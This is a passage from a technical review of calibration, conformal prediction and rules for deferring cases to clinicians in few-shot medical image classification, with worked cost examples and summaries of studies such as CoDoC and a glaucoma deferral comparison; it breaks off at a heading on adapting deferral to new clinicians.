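Leave-one-out testing avoids part of this problem. The clinic trains the classifier on nine of its ten images, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this for every image. Training ten times takes little time for a few-shot learner. But the classifiers tested this way are usually a little worse than the one the clinic will use, which is trained on all ten images, and ten results give only a rough estimate of calibration.

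### Temperature scaling

The most common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in their 2017 study of calibration. It divides the network's scores $z_k$ by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the predicted label. *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) describes choosing the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a validation set.

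A single number fitted to 20 labels depends heavily on one or two of them. Suppose the preferred class scores 3 points above the other in all 20 held-out cases, which gives a confidence of 95% in each.

| Correct out of 20 | Fitted temperature | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.16 | 80% |
| 18 | 1.37 | 90% |
| 19 | 1.02 | 95% |
| 20 | approaches 0 | approaches 100% |

The last row is dangerous because fitting $T$ when every held-out case is classified correctly removes all uncertainty from the classifier's predictions. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% gets all 20 cases right in 12% of samples, and with only five held-out cases it gets them all right in 59%. A penalty for moving $T$ away from 1 prevents this loss of uncertainty, but someone has to choose its strength.

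Even a well-estimated temperature has limits, because it changes every case in the same way. The tuned CLIP models discussed earlier tended to be underconfident on the classes they were tuned on and overconfident on the others, so a temperature that corrects one group makes the other worse. In a two-class task, dividing by $T$ also leaves the order of patients by confidence unchanged, so a classifier that is most confident where it is wrong will remain so. Xu and colleagues propose two temperatures that move uncertainty in opposite directions, to separate right predictions from wrong ones, although two are harder to estimate than one from the same 20 labels.

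### Learning the correction from earlier tasks

Earlier tasks often have plenty of labels, so the clinic could learn the correction from them. The simplest way is to find the best temperature for each earlier task and use the average for the new one. If the earlier temperatures range from 1.5 to 2.5 and average 2, the clinic would use 2. A score gap of 4 then becomes a confidence of 88%, and any temperature in that range would give between 83% and 94%. But if the clinic's own task needed a temperature of 4, the right confidence would be 73%.

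A more elaborate approach changes how the classifier trains. Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, learn how much label smoothing to use. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the right class with something slightly lower. With $K$ classes and a smoothing value $\omega$, the target for class $k$ becomes

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\omega)\,y_k + \frac{\omega}{K}.$$

With two classes and $\omega = 0.1$, the targets are 95% and 5%. The training loss is then lowest at a score gap of about 2.9, so it no longer keeps falling as the network's weights grow.

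Gradient descent can't use ECE to choose $\omega$, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't move any case to another bin or make a wrong answer right. Bohdal and colleagues replace ECE with a smooth approximation, in which each case belongs partly to several bins and correctness varies gradually with the right class's rank instead of being yes or no. Training alternates between updating the network on smoothed training labels and adjusting $\omega$ so that this update would have led to a lower approximate ECE on separate images.

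On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained this way had an ECE of 1.4%. Ordinary training gave 4.2%, and a fixed smoothing value of 0.05 gave 3.6%. However, training with the Brier score (the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label) gave 1.2% without learned smoothing.

Despite its name, Meta-Calibration learns from a single dataset rather than across few-shot tasks. It sets aside a tenth of the training images (5,000 for CIFAR-10) to choose the smoothing. The same two steps could run over many tasks, using each task's support set in the first step and further cases from that task in the second. Bohdal and colleagues suggest a similar approach for new domains, with the two steps using data from different sources. Each task would need many further cases because of the bias in ECE, and pooling cases across tasks could hide errors on individual tasks.

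All of these methods assume that the new task needs roughly the same correction as the old ones, which similar images do not guarantee. Suppose the earlier tasks were pairs of skin conditions that a good photograph can separate, but the clinic's A and B overlap in its scanner's images. Confidence that was justified on the earlier tasks would then be too high, even if the clinic's lesions looked much like the earlier ones. With ten or twenty labels, the clinic could detect only a large mismatch.

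### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the probabilities alone and returns a set of labels, such as {A} or {A, B}, that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. Vovk and collaborators developed the method over decades, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) recount in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Split conformal prediction, the most common version, uses $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$ it works as follows:

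1. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the classifier does badly on it. A simple choice is $s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$, one minus the probability of the true label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$.
3. Set the threshold to $\hat s = s_{(k)}$, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, include every label $y$ for which $1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat s$.

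The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The score of the new patient's true label is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it is among the $k$ lowest with probability at least $k/(n+1) \ge 1-\alpha$. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, though a poor one produces larger sets. Exchangeability fails when active labelling picks the calibration cases, or when the calibration images and the new image come from different scanners.

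### What 19 cases can guarantee

With 19 calibration cases and a 95% target, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.95 \rceil = 19$, so the threshold is the largest score. Suppose the image with that score shows condition B, and the classifier gave B a probability of 30%. The score is 0.7, and every label with a probability of at least 30% enters the set. A patient with an 80% chance of A gets {A}, while a patient with a 60% chance gets {A, B}. If the clinic had recorded the wrong diagnosis for just one image, and the classifier gave that diagnosis a probability of only 2%, the probability cutoff would fall to 2% and nearly every patient would get {A, B}.

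Average coverage is at least 95%, but the average is over calibration sets as well as patients, and the clinic has only one calibration set. If scores are continuous, coverage falls below $c$ only when all 19 calibration scores lie in the lowest fraction $c$ of the patient population's scores, which has probability $c^{19}$. For $c = 0.85$ this is 4.6%, so about one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 85%. For $c = 0.95$ it is 38%, so more than a third of calibration sets miss the target. In general, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while its lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

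With 18 cases, the formula gives $k = 19$, but there is no nineteenth score, so the set must include every label for every image. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) states that this happens whenever $n + 1 < 1/\alpha$. Avoiding it takes at least 9 cases for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target.

Even above the minimum, a label set may be of little use when there are only two conditions. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes two ways to satisfy a 90% coverage guarantee in a two-class task. In the first, 80% of patients get the right single label, 10% get the wrong one and 10% get both labels. In the second, 90% get both labels and 10% get the wrong single label, so every definite answer is wrong.

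Coverage can also be too low for the condition that matters most. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a skin-lesion classifier on 500 images and met their overall coverage target, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for all six other classes, including melanoma. Calibrating each class separately fixes this, but each class then needs its own minimum number of cases. If one in ten of the clinic's patients has B, the clinic would have to diagnose about 190 random patients to find 19 with B.

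### Taking the threshold from earlier tasks

To make conformal sets useful with few labels, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, 2021) moved most of the calibration to earlier tasks. For images, they meta-trained a prototypical network and scored each label by the distance between its prototype and the case. A second network predicted the threshold from leave-one-out scores, which are the distances from each support image to its class prototype when the prototype is computed without that image.

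The predicted threshold $\hat Q$ may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues correct it on $l$ further tasks with many labels. Let $F_i(v)$ be the share of cases in task $i$ whose true label scores at most $v$. The correction is the smallest number $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{i=1}^{l} F_i(\hat Q_i + \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The new task uses its own predicted threshold plus this $\lambda$. The formula resembles the one for ordinary conformal prediction, with tasks in place of cases. Since no $F_i$ can exceed 1, a 95% target requires at least 19 calibration tasks.

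Fisch and colleagues tested the method on ten-class tasks with 16 labelled examples per class. The table gives the average number of labels in a set.

| Test | Target | Conformal prediction on the new task alone | With earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95% | 10.00 | 3.80 |
| Photographs | 90% | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Relations in text | 95% | 10.00 | 1.65 |
| Relations in text | 90% | 1.84 | 1.39 |

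The comparison method returned all ten labels at 95% because it calibrated each class separately on 16 examples, and it needed at least 19 per class to rule out any label. The gains at 90% therefore better indicate what the earlier tasks contribute, and they are smaller but still useful.

The guarantee holds on average over tasks, provided the tasks are exchangeable. Coverage of 100% on nine tasks in ten and 50% on the tenth would satisfy a 95% target. Fisch and colleagues also offer a stricter version that accounts for the limited data in each calibration task, and its sets are barely larger, at 3.98 labels instead of 3.80. But that version still averages over new tasks, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for a clinic whose task is unusual.

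Researchers at King's College London describe meta-XB, a method whose coverage guarantee holds for every task. It uses cross-validation, so each label helps both to fit the classifier and to calibrate it. Coverage depends only on data from the new task, and meta-learning makes the prediction sets smaller. If the earlier tasks match the new one poorly, the clinic should therefore get larger sets rather than lower coverage.

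### Adapting and calibrating on the same images

Large pretrained models are often inaccurate on medical images without adaptation, but the few labelled images that could adapt them are also the only ones available for calibration. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues used the same images to adapt the model and then to calibrate it with ordinary split conformal prediction. The prediction sets became smaller, but coverage fell below the target. The classifier had learned from the calibration images but not from the new patient's image, so the scores of the calibration images and the new image were no longer exchangeable.

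Their solution, full conformal adaptation, treats the new image in the same way as the labelled ones. For every label that the new image might have, the procedure

1. adds the image to the support set with that label,
2. refits the classifier on the enlarged set,
3. scores all the images, including the new one, and
4. keeps the label if the new image's score is not too high compared with the others.

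When the procedure tries the true label, the new image is one more correctly labelled example, so exchangeability holds again. But the procedure requires one refit per label for every patient. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues make the refits fast with a formula that needs no gradient steps. For each class, it sums the image features and adds the vector of the class's text description, so the text counts about as much as one extra image. On a skin dataset with 16 classes, an image takes about 30 milliseconds, compared with at least 2.8 seconds using gradient descent.

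The experiments covered three medical vision-language models and nine tasks with 4 to 19 classes. With 16 images per class, full conformal adaptation kept average coverage at the target, and its prediction sets were nearly 27% smaller than those of split conformal prediction. Some of this gain comes from adaptation itself, because the split conformal sets came from unadapted models and adaptation raised accuracy by 16.9 points on average. A fairer comparison would have applied split conformal prediction to an adapted model, using half of the images for adaptation and the other half for calibration.

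On individual datasets, coverage often missed the target, even for split conformal prediction. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point to the small samples, differences between patients, and support sets that had equal numbers of each class when the test data did not. Full conformal adaptation has the same minimum sample size as split conformal prediction. A clinic with five images of A and five of B could aim for 90% coverage, but at 95% every patient would get both labels.

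### Does the guarantee mean much with a small calibration set?

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual conformal guarantee can mislead doctors into thinking small calibration sets are good enough, because it holds for sets of any size. The guarantee describes an average over many calibration sets, as if the hospital collected a new one before each round of use. A real hospital would calibrate once, or rarely, and use the same threshold for all its patients.

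They demonstrated this on images of nine types of colon tissue. With a 90% coverage target, 19% of ten-image calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% ($0.85^{10}$) expected from the beta distribution. With 200 images, no calibration set in their experiment fell below 85%, although the beta distribution still gives this a probability of about 1.5%.

One option is to choose the threshold so that, with a stated confidence, coverage exceeds a minimum for the one calibration set in use. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) does this with engineering examples, but the same arithmetic applies in a clinic. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the ordinary threshold is the 91st-lowest score, and about 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. To be 95% confident of at least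 90% coverage, the clinic would use the 96th-lowest score instead. This raises average coverage to 95% but makes the prediction sets larger. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the same correction and adds a version for the coverage observed in a hospital's next $m$ patients.

The stronger guarantee needs about three times as many cases before it allows anything smaller than the full set of labels:

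| Coverage | Minimum cases, guaranteed on average | Minimum cases, guaranteed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6 | 19 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

Kladny and colleagues know of this kind of guarantee and say that their objection does not generally apply to methods built around it, but they doubt that it is useful without very large calibration sets. The minimum numbers of calibration cases are not very large, but at the minimum the threshold is the highest calibration score, so the prediction sets are large and a single unusual case can determine their size.

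Full conformal adaptation is open to the same objection. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that split conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for the particular sample in use, but full conformal prediction needs stronger assumptions to do so. A clinic that uses the same images for adaptation and calibration gets smaller sets on average but loses this protection against an unlucky sample.

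Other methods use outside information. Fisch and colleagues draw on earlier tasks, and *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* uses synthetic data to produce more informative prediction sets when real cases are scarce. How much either method would help the clinic depends on how closely the outside data resemble its own cases.

Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether extra labels should go to calibration or to improving the classifier. For a clinic with two conditions and 40 new labels, splitting them is probably sensible. Twenty more training images could help the classifier tell the two conditions apart, whereas label sets based on so few cases would often contain both. The other 20, chosen at random and kept out of training, would be too few to confirm that predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time, but they would expose a serious error. If only 60% of such predictions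 were correct, the Wilson interval would exclude 90% about 95% of the time.

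## Setting the rule for deferring to a clinician

Once the clinic has a probability for each patient, it has to decide which patients the software may handle alone. Chow's 1970 rule assigns a penalty of 1 to every wrong answer and a fixed penalty $c$ to every deferral. The software should then answer only if it is at least $1-c$ confident, as Mozannar and Sontag explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). With two conditions and $c = 0.1$, the software defers every patient whose probability of disease lies between 10% and 90%. The range is symmetrical because the rule treats missed disease and false alarms as equally bad, which is seldom true in medicine.

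### From costs to a range of probabilities

Suppose that missing a case of condition B costs 100, a false alarm costs 5 and a doctor's review costs 2, all in the same unit of harm. The 2 covers the doctor's time and the patient's wait, and for now the doctor is always right. If $p$ is the probability of B, the expected costs are

$$\text{clear} = 100p, \qquad \text{treat} = 5(1-p), \qquad \text{defer} = 2.$$

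Clearing the patient has a lower expected loss than a review only when $100p < 2$, or $p < 0.02$. Treating has a lower expected loss than a review only when $5(1-p) < 2$, or $p > 0.60$. The clinic should defer patients whose $p$ is between 0.02 and 0.60. A review reduces expected loss most at $p = 5/105$, or about 0.048, where clearing and treating both have an expected loss of about 4.8. If the loss from a review were higher than that, the clinic should never defer.

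Doctors make mistakes too. If the reviewer misses a fraction $a$ of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for a fraction $b$ of healthy ones, deferral costs

$$2 + 100\,a\,p + 5\,b\,(1-p).$$

With both error rates at 10%, this is $2.5 + 9.5p$, and the range shrinks to between about 0.028 and 0.172.

| Reviewer's error rate | Defer from | Defer up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.600 |
| 5% | 0.024 | 0.282 |
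| 10% | 0.028 | 0.172 |
| 20% | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| 30% | never | never |

The upper limit falls quickly because the reviewer now sends home some patients whom the software would have treated. At $p = 0.5$, treating costs 2.5 per patient, while review by a doctor with a 10% error rate costs 7.25. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rate doesn't depend on the software's score. If she struggles with the same images as the software, the range should be narrower still.

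If the clinic has fewer review slots than the range requires, it can raise the penalty for a review in the formula until the number of deferred cases matches the number of slots. With a perfect reviewer, raising the penalty from 2 to 4 narrows the range to 0.04–0.20.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the software gives a patient a 0.01 probability of B, but the true probability is 0.05. Under the perfect-review rule, the software clears the patient, which has an expected loss of 5, compared with 2 for a review. Among 1,000 such patients, it would miss 50 cases of B. The opposite mistake does less harm. If the software gives 0.05 and the true probability is 0.01, the patient is sent for a review with a loss of 2, when clearing the patient would have had an expected loss of 1.

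A small calibration sample will often fail to reveal that a model dangerously understates the probability of disease. If the clinic checks 20 patients whose predicted probability is 0.01 but whose true probability is 0.05, it has a 36% chance of finding no disease. It would need to check 59 such patients for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Averaging over several classifiers helps here. If half of them give a patient a 1% chance of B and the other half give 9%, the average is 5%, so the rule defers the patient. A single classifier might have given 1%, and the patient would have gone home.

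### Learned deferral

The cost rule above uses the same error rates for the doctor on every patient. Learned deferral estimates case by case whether she would do better than the software. When every mistake costs the same and a review is free, Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule is to defer whenever

$$\max_k P(Y = k \mid x) \le P(M = Y \mid x),$$

where $Y$ is the true condition and $M$ is the doctor's diagnosis. If the software is 70% confident about a lesion and the doctor gets 85% of such lesions right, the software should defer. If she gets only 60% right, it should decide. Threshold deferral treats both lesions alike, because the software's confidence is the same. The doctor may also know things that the image doesn't show, such as the patient's history, and her past decisions reflect that knowledge.

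Like ECE, the number of mistakes is unsuitable for gradient descent, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth "surrogate" loss. The network gets one extra output for deferral, written $\perp$, and a softmax turns all the scores into shares $q$ that add up to one. For an image with true condition $y$ and doctor's diagnosis $m$, the loss is

$$L = -\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_\perp.$$

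If the doctor was wrong, only the first term remains, and the network learns to classify the image itself. If she was right, the loss rewards both the correct class and deferral, which compete for the same total. Let $a$ be her chance of being right on images like $x$. The expected loss is lowest at

$$q_k = \frac{P(Y=k \mid x)}{1+a}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

For the lesion with a 70% chance of A, a 30% chance of B and a doctor who is right 85% of the time, the shares are 0.38 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.46 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, as the optimal rule requires.

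To handle unequal costs, a more general version of the loss weights each action by how far its cost falls below that of the worst action. With a perfect reviewer and the clinic's costs, the weights for a patient with B are 0 for clearing, 100 for treating and 98 for deferring. For a healthy patient, they are 5, 0 and 3. If the probability of B is $p$, the average weight for deferring is $3 + 95p$, which is the largest of the three exactly when $p$ is between 0.02 and 0.60. The trained network should therefore reproduce the cost rule.

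Training the classifier as usual and estimating the doctor's accuracy separately also leads to the best rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Mozannar and Sontag describe how this approach can fail with a simple model. Suppose the patients fall into two groups, the doctor diagnoses the larger group perfectly, and no single straight line separates the conditions in both groups. A linear classifier trained on everyone may fit neither group well. A system that learns classification and deferral together can leave the larger group to the doctor and fit its line to the smaller one. A clinic that fits a linear classifier to frozen features is using a simple model of this kind.

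The 2020 loss doesn't guarantee that training finds this solution, because its proof of optimality assumes that the network can represent any function. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) therefore adds the requirement that minimising the loss should find a classifier and deferral rule that make no mistakes together, if the chosen family contains such a pair. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that the 2020 loss doesn't meet this requirement and that the replacement proposed in 2023 does. They later developed losses with both guarantees.

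The 2020 loss can also give impossible estimates of the doctor's accuracy. At the optimum, $a = q_\perp/(1-q_\perp)$, but a real network doesn't reach the optimum exactly. If it gives deferral a share of 0.6, the formula puts the doctor's accuracy at 150%. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) traces the problem to the loss treating the deferral output the same way as the classes. The paper's asymmetric softmax keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

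Lack of data is the main obstacle to learning a deferral rule in a clinic with only a few labelled images. Each training case needs an image, a confirmed diagnosis and the doctor's own earlier diagnosis. If she was right on nine of the clinic's ten images, her one mistake is almost no evidence of which lesions she finds hard, and there are no earlier diagnoses for a new doctor.

### Tuning a range of scores for a locked system

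Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they are not allowed to retrain. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, leaves the software unchanged and learns only which of the software's scores should lead to deferral. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tuned CoDoC on past cases that had the software's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022).

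Suppose the software clears every patient with a score below some operating point. For a patient it would clear, deferral matters only if the clinician would find disease. That helps if the patient is ill and hurts if the patient is healthy. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on sensitivity (the share of diseased patients found) and $1-\lambda$ the weight on specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). At a score $z$ below the operating point, the advantage of deferring is

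$$A(z) = \lambda\, f(z, \text{clinician finds disease} \mid \text{ill}) - (1-\lambda)\, f(z, \text{clinician finds disease} \mid \text{healthy}),$$

where $f$ is how often that combination of score and decision occurs. Above the operating point, deferral matters only if the clinician would clear the patient, and the signs reverse. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive.

A simpler method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that works best on past cases. But past cases include few patients with the disease, so many pairs do equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimated frequencies, which gives definite points where the advantage changes sign. Smoothing reduces the need for data, but for British mammograms the developers still fitted the rule on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used about 48,600 more to choose settings such as the amount of smoothing.

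In the British test of 25,856 women, two readers had examined each mammogram, with a third opinion where needed. They found 67.6% of cancers (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 96.1% of healthy women (specificity). With CoDoC deferring to the same process, one setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. Another raised specificity to 96.9% and sensitivity to 68.3%, which cuts false alarms by about a fifth, although the paper's abstract gives 25%. The number of human readings fell by 1.4 per woman. A smaller American test showed a larger gain in specificity, 90.9% against 84.5% for radiologists, but its sensitivity of 96.7% corresponds to roughly 29 of 30 cancers.

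The CoDoC results also show that a deferral rule can do little with an uninformative score. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the system's score could have significantly improved the results. All these results come from decisions that clinicians had already made, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if they knew the software had deferred to them.

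### Curves of error against deferral rate

Researchers usually compare deferral methods by ranking cases from most to least uncertain. They defer the top 5%, 10%, 20% and so on, and plot the error rate on the cases that remain. Random deferral gives a flat curve on average. If a classifier has a 17% error rate, a perfect ranking would bring the curve to zero at a deferral rate of 17%.

*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) gives one point on such a curve. The paper's network sorts viruses that carry gene therapies into three types by their cargo. Deferring 34.5% of 310 samples lowered the error rate on the rest from 16.8% to 6.9%. By the paper's percentages, a human would review about 107 samples, 37 of them misclassified, and 14 errors would remain among the others. The reviewer would check about two correct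 answers for every wrong one. The uncertainty score is derived from the geometry of probability vectors, but it depends only on the probability of the predicted class and always falls as that probability rises, so it ranks cases in the same order as ordinary confidence.

These curves don't account for the reviewer's accuracy, so the error rate on the remaining cases can fall even if she gets every deferred case wrong. They can also make a useful rule look bad when a disease is rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 patients have glaucoma and the software alone misses 150 of them. A rule that defers 290 of the 300 to a good reviewer would leave far fewer patients undiagnosed. But if the software misses the other ten, its balanced accuracy on the remaining patients would be about 50%.

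### Learned deferral against uncertainty scores

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches on medical images. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of them with glaucoma, and kept a tenth for testing. All seven methods started from the same type of network, a ResNet50.

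Two methods learned when to defer. The one-stage method trained classification and deferral together, using a loss published by Mao and colleagues in 2024. The two-stage method first trained several networks, then trained a small network to take their outputs and either choose a diagnosis or defer. To vary the deferral rate, the researchers trained ten versions of each method with different penalties for deferring.

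The other five deferred whenever an uncertainty score passed a threshold. One used the softmax output directly and was most uncertain at 50%. The others ran each image ten times and measured the variance of the outputs:

- An ensemble used separately trained networks.
- SWAG fitted a normal distribution to the weights that a network passed through late in training, then drew ten sets of weights from it.
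- A Bayesian neural network learned a distribution for every weight.
- MC dropout switched off random units after the last pooling layer.

On ordinary test images, balanced accuracy rose, as it should, when the softmax, SWAG and Bayesian methods deferred more patients. With MC dropout, it fell steadily, so the method was deferring patients whom the network had classified correctly. Because its dropout affected only the end of the network, its scores could not reflect uncertainty about the image features.

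Both learned methods improved at first as the deferral rate rose, but one began to deteriorate at about 15% and the other at about 40%. Slight changes in the deferral cost caused large changes in the deferral rate. The two-stage method mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner call this an unwanted shortcut. Deferring these eyes could be partly sensible under the clinic's cost rule, which gives missed disease a high weight, but it greatly lowers balanced accuracy on the remaining patients.

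They then added five levels of noise and five levels of blur to the test images. Blur made little difference to most methods. With moderate noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more. SWAG gave the best results overall and MC dropout the worst. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made the one-stage method defer fewer patients. The two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate on noisy images.

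Most uncertainty scores were close to zero, and a small change in the deferral threshold sometimes sent every patient to the doctor. The Bayesian network's scores differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place, which would make a threshold hard to set in practice.

The last test used photographs from a camera that had supplied none of the training images. The table shows results without any deferral.

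| Method | Balanced accuracy, known cameras | Glaucoma found | Balanced accuracy, new camera | Glaucoma found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 73.5% | 49.4% | 50.8% | 4.2% |
| Softmax | 73.5% | 53.2% | 44.4% | 4.2% |
| SWAG | 76.6% | 70.5% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Bayesian network | 67.4% | 39.0% | 54.1% | 16.7% |
| MC dropout | 76.6% | 64.6% | 55.2% | 29.2% |
| Learned, one-stage | 74.6% | 64.3% | 54.8% | 58.3% |
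| Learned, two-stage | 71.1% | 44.2% | 49.6% | 0.0% |

No model was usable on the new camera, since guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. SWAG found 71% of the glaucoma cases, but only because it flagged most eyes, including 79% of the healthy ones. Wundram and Baumgartner considered it meaningless to study deferral on these images and did not do so. A clinic with a new camera would still want to know whether the uncertainty scores rose enough to send every patient to a doctor.

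The study's results favour uncertainty scores, and SWAG in particular, but they cover one dataset, one disease and two learned methods. The study also leaves out the main attraction of learned deferral, because neither method used any doctor's decisions. In the two-stage loss, a constant $\beta$ replaces the term that records whether the doctor was right, and by the same algebra as before, the ideal network defers whenever its confidence is at most $\beta$. This is Chow's rule, which a threshold on the softmax can apply without retraining. It may also explain the instability, because if most confidences are close to 100%, a small change in $\beta$ changes the deferral decision for many patients at once. The result is therefore weak evidence about learned deferral with good records of a particular doctor's decisions. The models also had about 71,000 training images, so SWAG's success may not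 carry over to a classifier fitted to ten images.

### Calibration or ranking

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, argues that calibration is the wrong goal for deferral. A deferral rule needs wrong answers to have higher uncertainty scores than right ones, and temperature scaling, a calibration method, doesn't change the order of the scores. He tested this on a network that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs and defers individual pixels. A wrong pixel had a higher score than a correct one 88.1% of the time when the uncertainty came from flipping and rotating the image, and 72.2% of the time with MC dropout, and temperature scaling changed neither number.

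The results depended heavily on how the uncertainty scores were used. Deferring the most uncertain quarter of pixels in each image cut the error rate on the rest from 6.4% to 1.3%, although the exact figure is uncertain because a separate comparison in the paper shows a slightly smaller reduction with 30% deferred. Another rule, which prioritised uncertain pixels with a probability near 50%, cut the error rate to 2.9% while deferring only 12.1% of pixels.

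Temperature scaling made calibration worse in this experiment. The ECE rose from 3.5% to 4.3% with MC dropout and to 3.9% with the flipped images, so Maganti never tested a better-calibrated model and his results don't show that calibration is useless. A model that is right on 99% of the predictions it makes with 99% confidence, and 60% of those it makes with 60% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, and its errors are concentrated where its confidence is low. This contradicts his claim that calibration requires errors to be spread out while deferral requires them to be concentrated. His test set had 20 images, and no clinicians took part. He does identify a danger that affects both approaches. If the network confidently labels a thin vessel as background, those pixels get low uncertainty scores and nobody reviews them.

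In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that better probabilities do improve deferral when each deferral has a fixed cost. Their system estimates the expected loss of each prediction and defers if it exceeds that cost. On small photographs, they estimated a weak classifier's loss using a stronger network's probabilities instead of those from a model of the classifier's own type. The average error of the estimates fell from 0.76 to 0.45, and with a deferral cost of 0.5, the total cost fell from 0.41 to 0.32. A stronger network also ranks cases better, so these gains don't come from calibration alone. When Vasilyev and colleagues tried a standard rescaling of the probabilities, their loss estimates got worse. Better estimates also didn't always lower the total cost. For a better classifier and a deferral cost of 0.2, estimates with an error of 0.48 led to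 a total cost of 0.22, while estimates with an error of 1.48 led to 0.17.

A good ranking is enough if both mistakes are equally bad and the clinic always reviews the least confident 10% of patients, but applying the cost rule's limits of 0.02 and 0.60 requires the probabilities themselves to be right. The glaucoma networks' probabilities could be far too high, because Wundram and Baumgartner oversampled glaucoma in training to make up for its rarity. If that made both classes equally common and the network was otherwise calibrated, a score of 0.65 would mean a true probability of about 0.054 among patients of whom 3% have glaucoma. A clinic following the rule would treat such a patient at an expected cost of 4.7, when a review would cost 2.

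Even a clinic with a fixed number of review slots needs calibrated probabilities when the costs are unequal. It should review the patients for whom a review saves most, which here means those near 0.048. Suppose the software halves every probability of disease, which leaves the patients in the same order:

| True probability | True saving from a perfect review | Stated probability | Apparent saving |
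|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.75 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 2.25 |

The first patient should have the highest priority but ranks last. A clinic with one review slot would give it to the second patient and send the first one home with a 5% chance of disease.

A clinic with 20 calibration cases can't verify probabilities this small, but it can lower the limit below which the software may clear a patient. If the stated probability could plausibly be five times too low, the limit should fall from 0.02 to 0.004. Some of the extra reviews will cost 2 each for patients the software could have cleared at an expected cost of 0.4. If most of the clinic's patients fall between the two limits, the doctor will review nearly everyone until the clinic has more labels.

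## Adapting deferral to a clinician the system has not seen

A deferral rule learned from one doctor's decisions reflects that doctor's skills, so it can misroute patients when another doctor is on duty. Suppose the software is 70% confident on both dark lesions and blurred ones. The first doctor gets 85% of the dark lesions right but only 60% of the blurred ones, so the system defers the dark lesions to her and decides the blurred ones itself. Her replacement gets 60% of the dark lesions and 85% of the blurred ones right. Under the same rule, he gets 40 of every 100 dark lesions wrong, compared with 30 if the software had decided, and the software gets 30 of every 100 blurred lesions wrong, compared with 15 if he had decided. Retraining the system for him would require his diagnoses of many past cases.

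Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, treat adapting to a new doctor as few-shot learning, with each doctor as a task. A doctor's support set contains expert demonstrations, which are past cases with a confirmed diagnosis and that doctor's own decision. The system trains on many doctors so that it can adjust to a new one from a few demonstrations.

### The population model

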